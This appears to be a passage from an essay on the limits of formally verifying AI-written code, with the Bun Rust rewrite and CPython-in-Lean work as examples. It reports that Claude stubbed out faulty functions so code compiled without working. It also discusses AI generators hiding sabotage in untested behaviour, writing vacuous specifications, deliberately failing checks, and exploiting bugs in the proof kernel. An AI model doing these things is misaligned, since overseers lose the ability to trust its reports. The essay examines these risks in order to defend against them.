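The Rust version still had 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before the change and no longer did. Sumner has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an internal check also carried out a necessary step, registering a file. Zig always runs such a check, but Rust leaves it out of the version that users receive, so the file was never registered there. The developers' debugging version worked, so tests on it would have found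 nothing wrong. A proof that the released versions were equivalent would have failed at this line.

Another regression came from a placeholder number that nobody had replaced. It lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only a test with more long filenames than the new limit would have exposed the mistake.

One known regression for every 28,000 lines of original code is a good result for accidental errors. It is much less reassuring about sabotage, because a generator that can read the tests can put the sabotage in behaviour that no test checks.

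However, nobody would have wanted a proof of exact equivalence, because the new version fixed 128 bugs in the old one and the rewrite was meant to eliminate memory errors. Whoever wrote the specification would have had to define which of the old version's behaviors were wrong and require the new version to match the rest.

Tests and proofs can also work together. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents copied functions from CPython, the standard program for running Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But the proofs are about the copies, so how much they establish about CPython depends on how well the tests checked that the copies match the originals.

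### Incomplete and sabotaged specifications

A proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose a company requires that no record more than thirty days old remain after its clean-up script has run. A script that deletes the entire database meets this requirement. If the company also requires that every other record remain, a script that first sends a copy of the records to an outside address still meets both requirements. The company can forbid network messages as well, but someone has to think of each harm before adding a requirement against it.

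AI systems can exploit such gaps without any intent to harm. During the Bun rewrite, Sumner told Claude to get all the parts to compile. Claude replaced faulty functions with stubs (empty stand-ins), so the code compiled but didn't do what it was supposed to.

Letting the generator write the specification is riskier still. Every program satisfies a requirement that begins "whenever n is above 10 and below 5", because no such n exists, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. A real example would be harder to spot. One file might require that only authorised users can read a record, while a distant file defines "authorised" to include everyone.

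Keles argues that AI has weakened the old protection against empty specifications. People used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because proofs took years, researchers staked their reputations on them, and other experts reviewed the work and built on it. Keles guesses that AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, far more than experts can review. He therefore wants every claim of verification to name the property proved and list what readers still have to trust.

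Others who use AI for proofs have had the same difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the part people had to trust was harder than writing the proofs.

The company can test a specification by trying to prove that bad programs meet it. If an AI model can prove that the twenty-day clean-up script meets the specification, the specification has a gap. The company should use a model other than the generator for this test, because the generator might fail on purpose. The test will still miss any kind of sabotage that the company doesn't think to try.

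### Effects outside the model

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the program and the machine, which may differ from the real ones. Category Labs, which has verified parts of the Monad blockchain, warns that verification can miss bugs when the finished code differs from the model.

Proving facts about compiled code closes some of these gaps. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof about an entire compiled Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about what the compiler produced. But as Keles points out, people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux.

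The model used in a proof often leaves out running time. Suppose a login program must accept the right password and reject all others. One version compares the whole password before it answers, and another stops at the first wrong letter. Both satisfy the specification, but the second takes slightly longer when more of the leading letters are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure this difference needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. A specification can forbid such differences only if the model includes time or the sequence of instructions that run.

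The software that a verified program runs on can also be faulty. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in the Lean runtime, which the program depends on but the proof didn't cover.

### Errors in the checker

An error in the checker could make it accept a false proof. Lean reduces this risk by leaving the final check to a small core called the kernel. But according to Keles, people who discuss new Lean proofs now consider whether a language model might have exploited a bug in the kernel. A model that writes millions of lines could find such a bug by accident, and a model attempting sabotage could search for one.

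A second checker, written by different people, gives good protection because a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both. Two proof checkers are less likely to miss the same error than two monitors that read code, because each checker applies a short list of exact rules.

### Goals that nobody can state precisely

For some software, nobody can say exactly what "correct" means. Keles compares a database to a car's engine, because engineers can say precisely what it should do. A user interface is more like the car's seat, because comfort depends on taste and no formula defines it. Even some basic software lacks an exact definition. Andrews and Zhang note that, in practice, "Python" means whatever CPython does.

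A company can still ask for proofs of particular properties. Nobody can define the right ranking of job applicants, but a generator could prove that its ranking program never uses an applicant's age. The proof would hold even if the program used the year the applicant left school instead.
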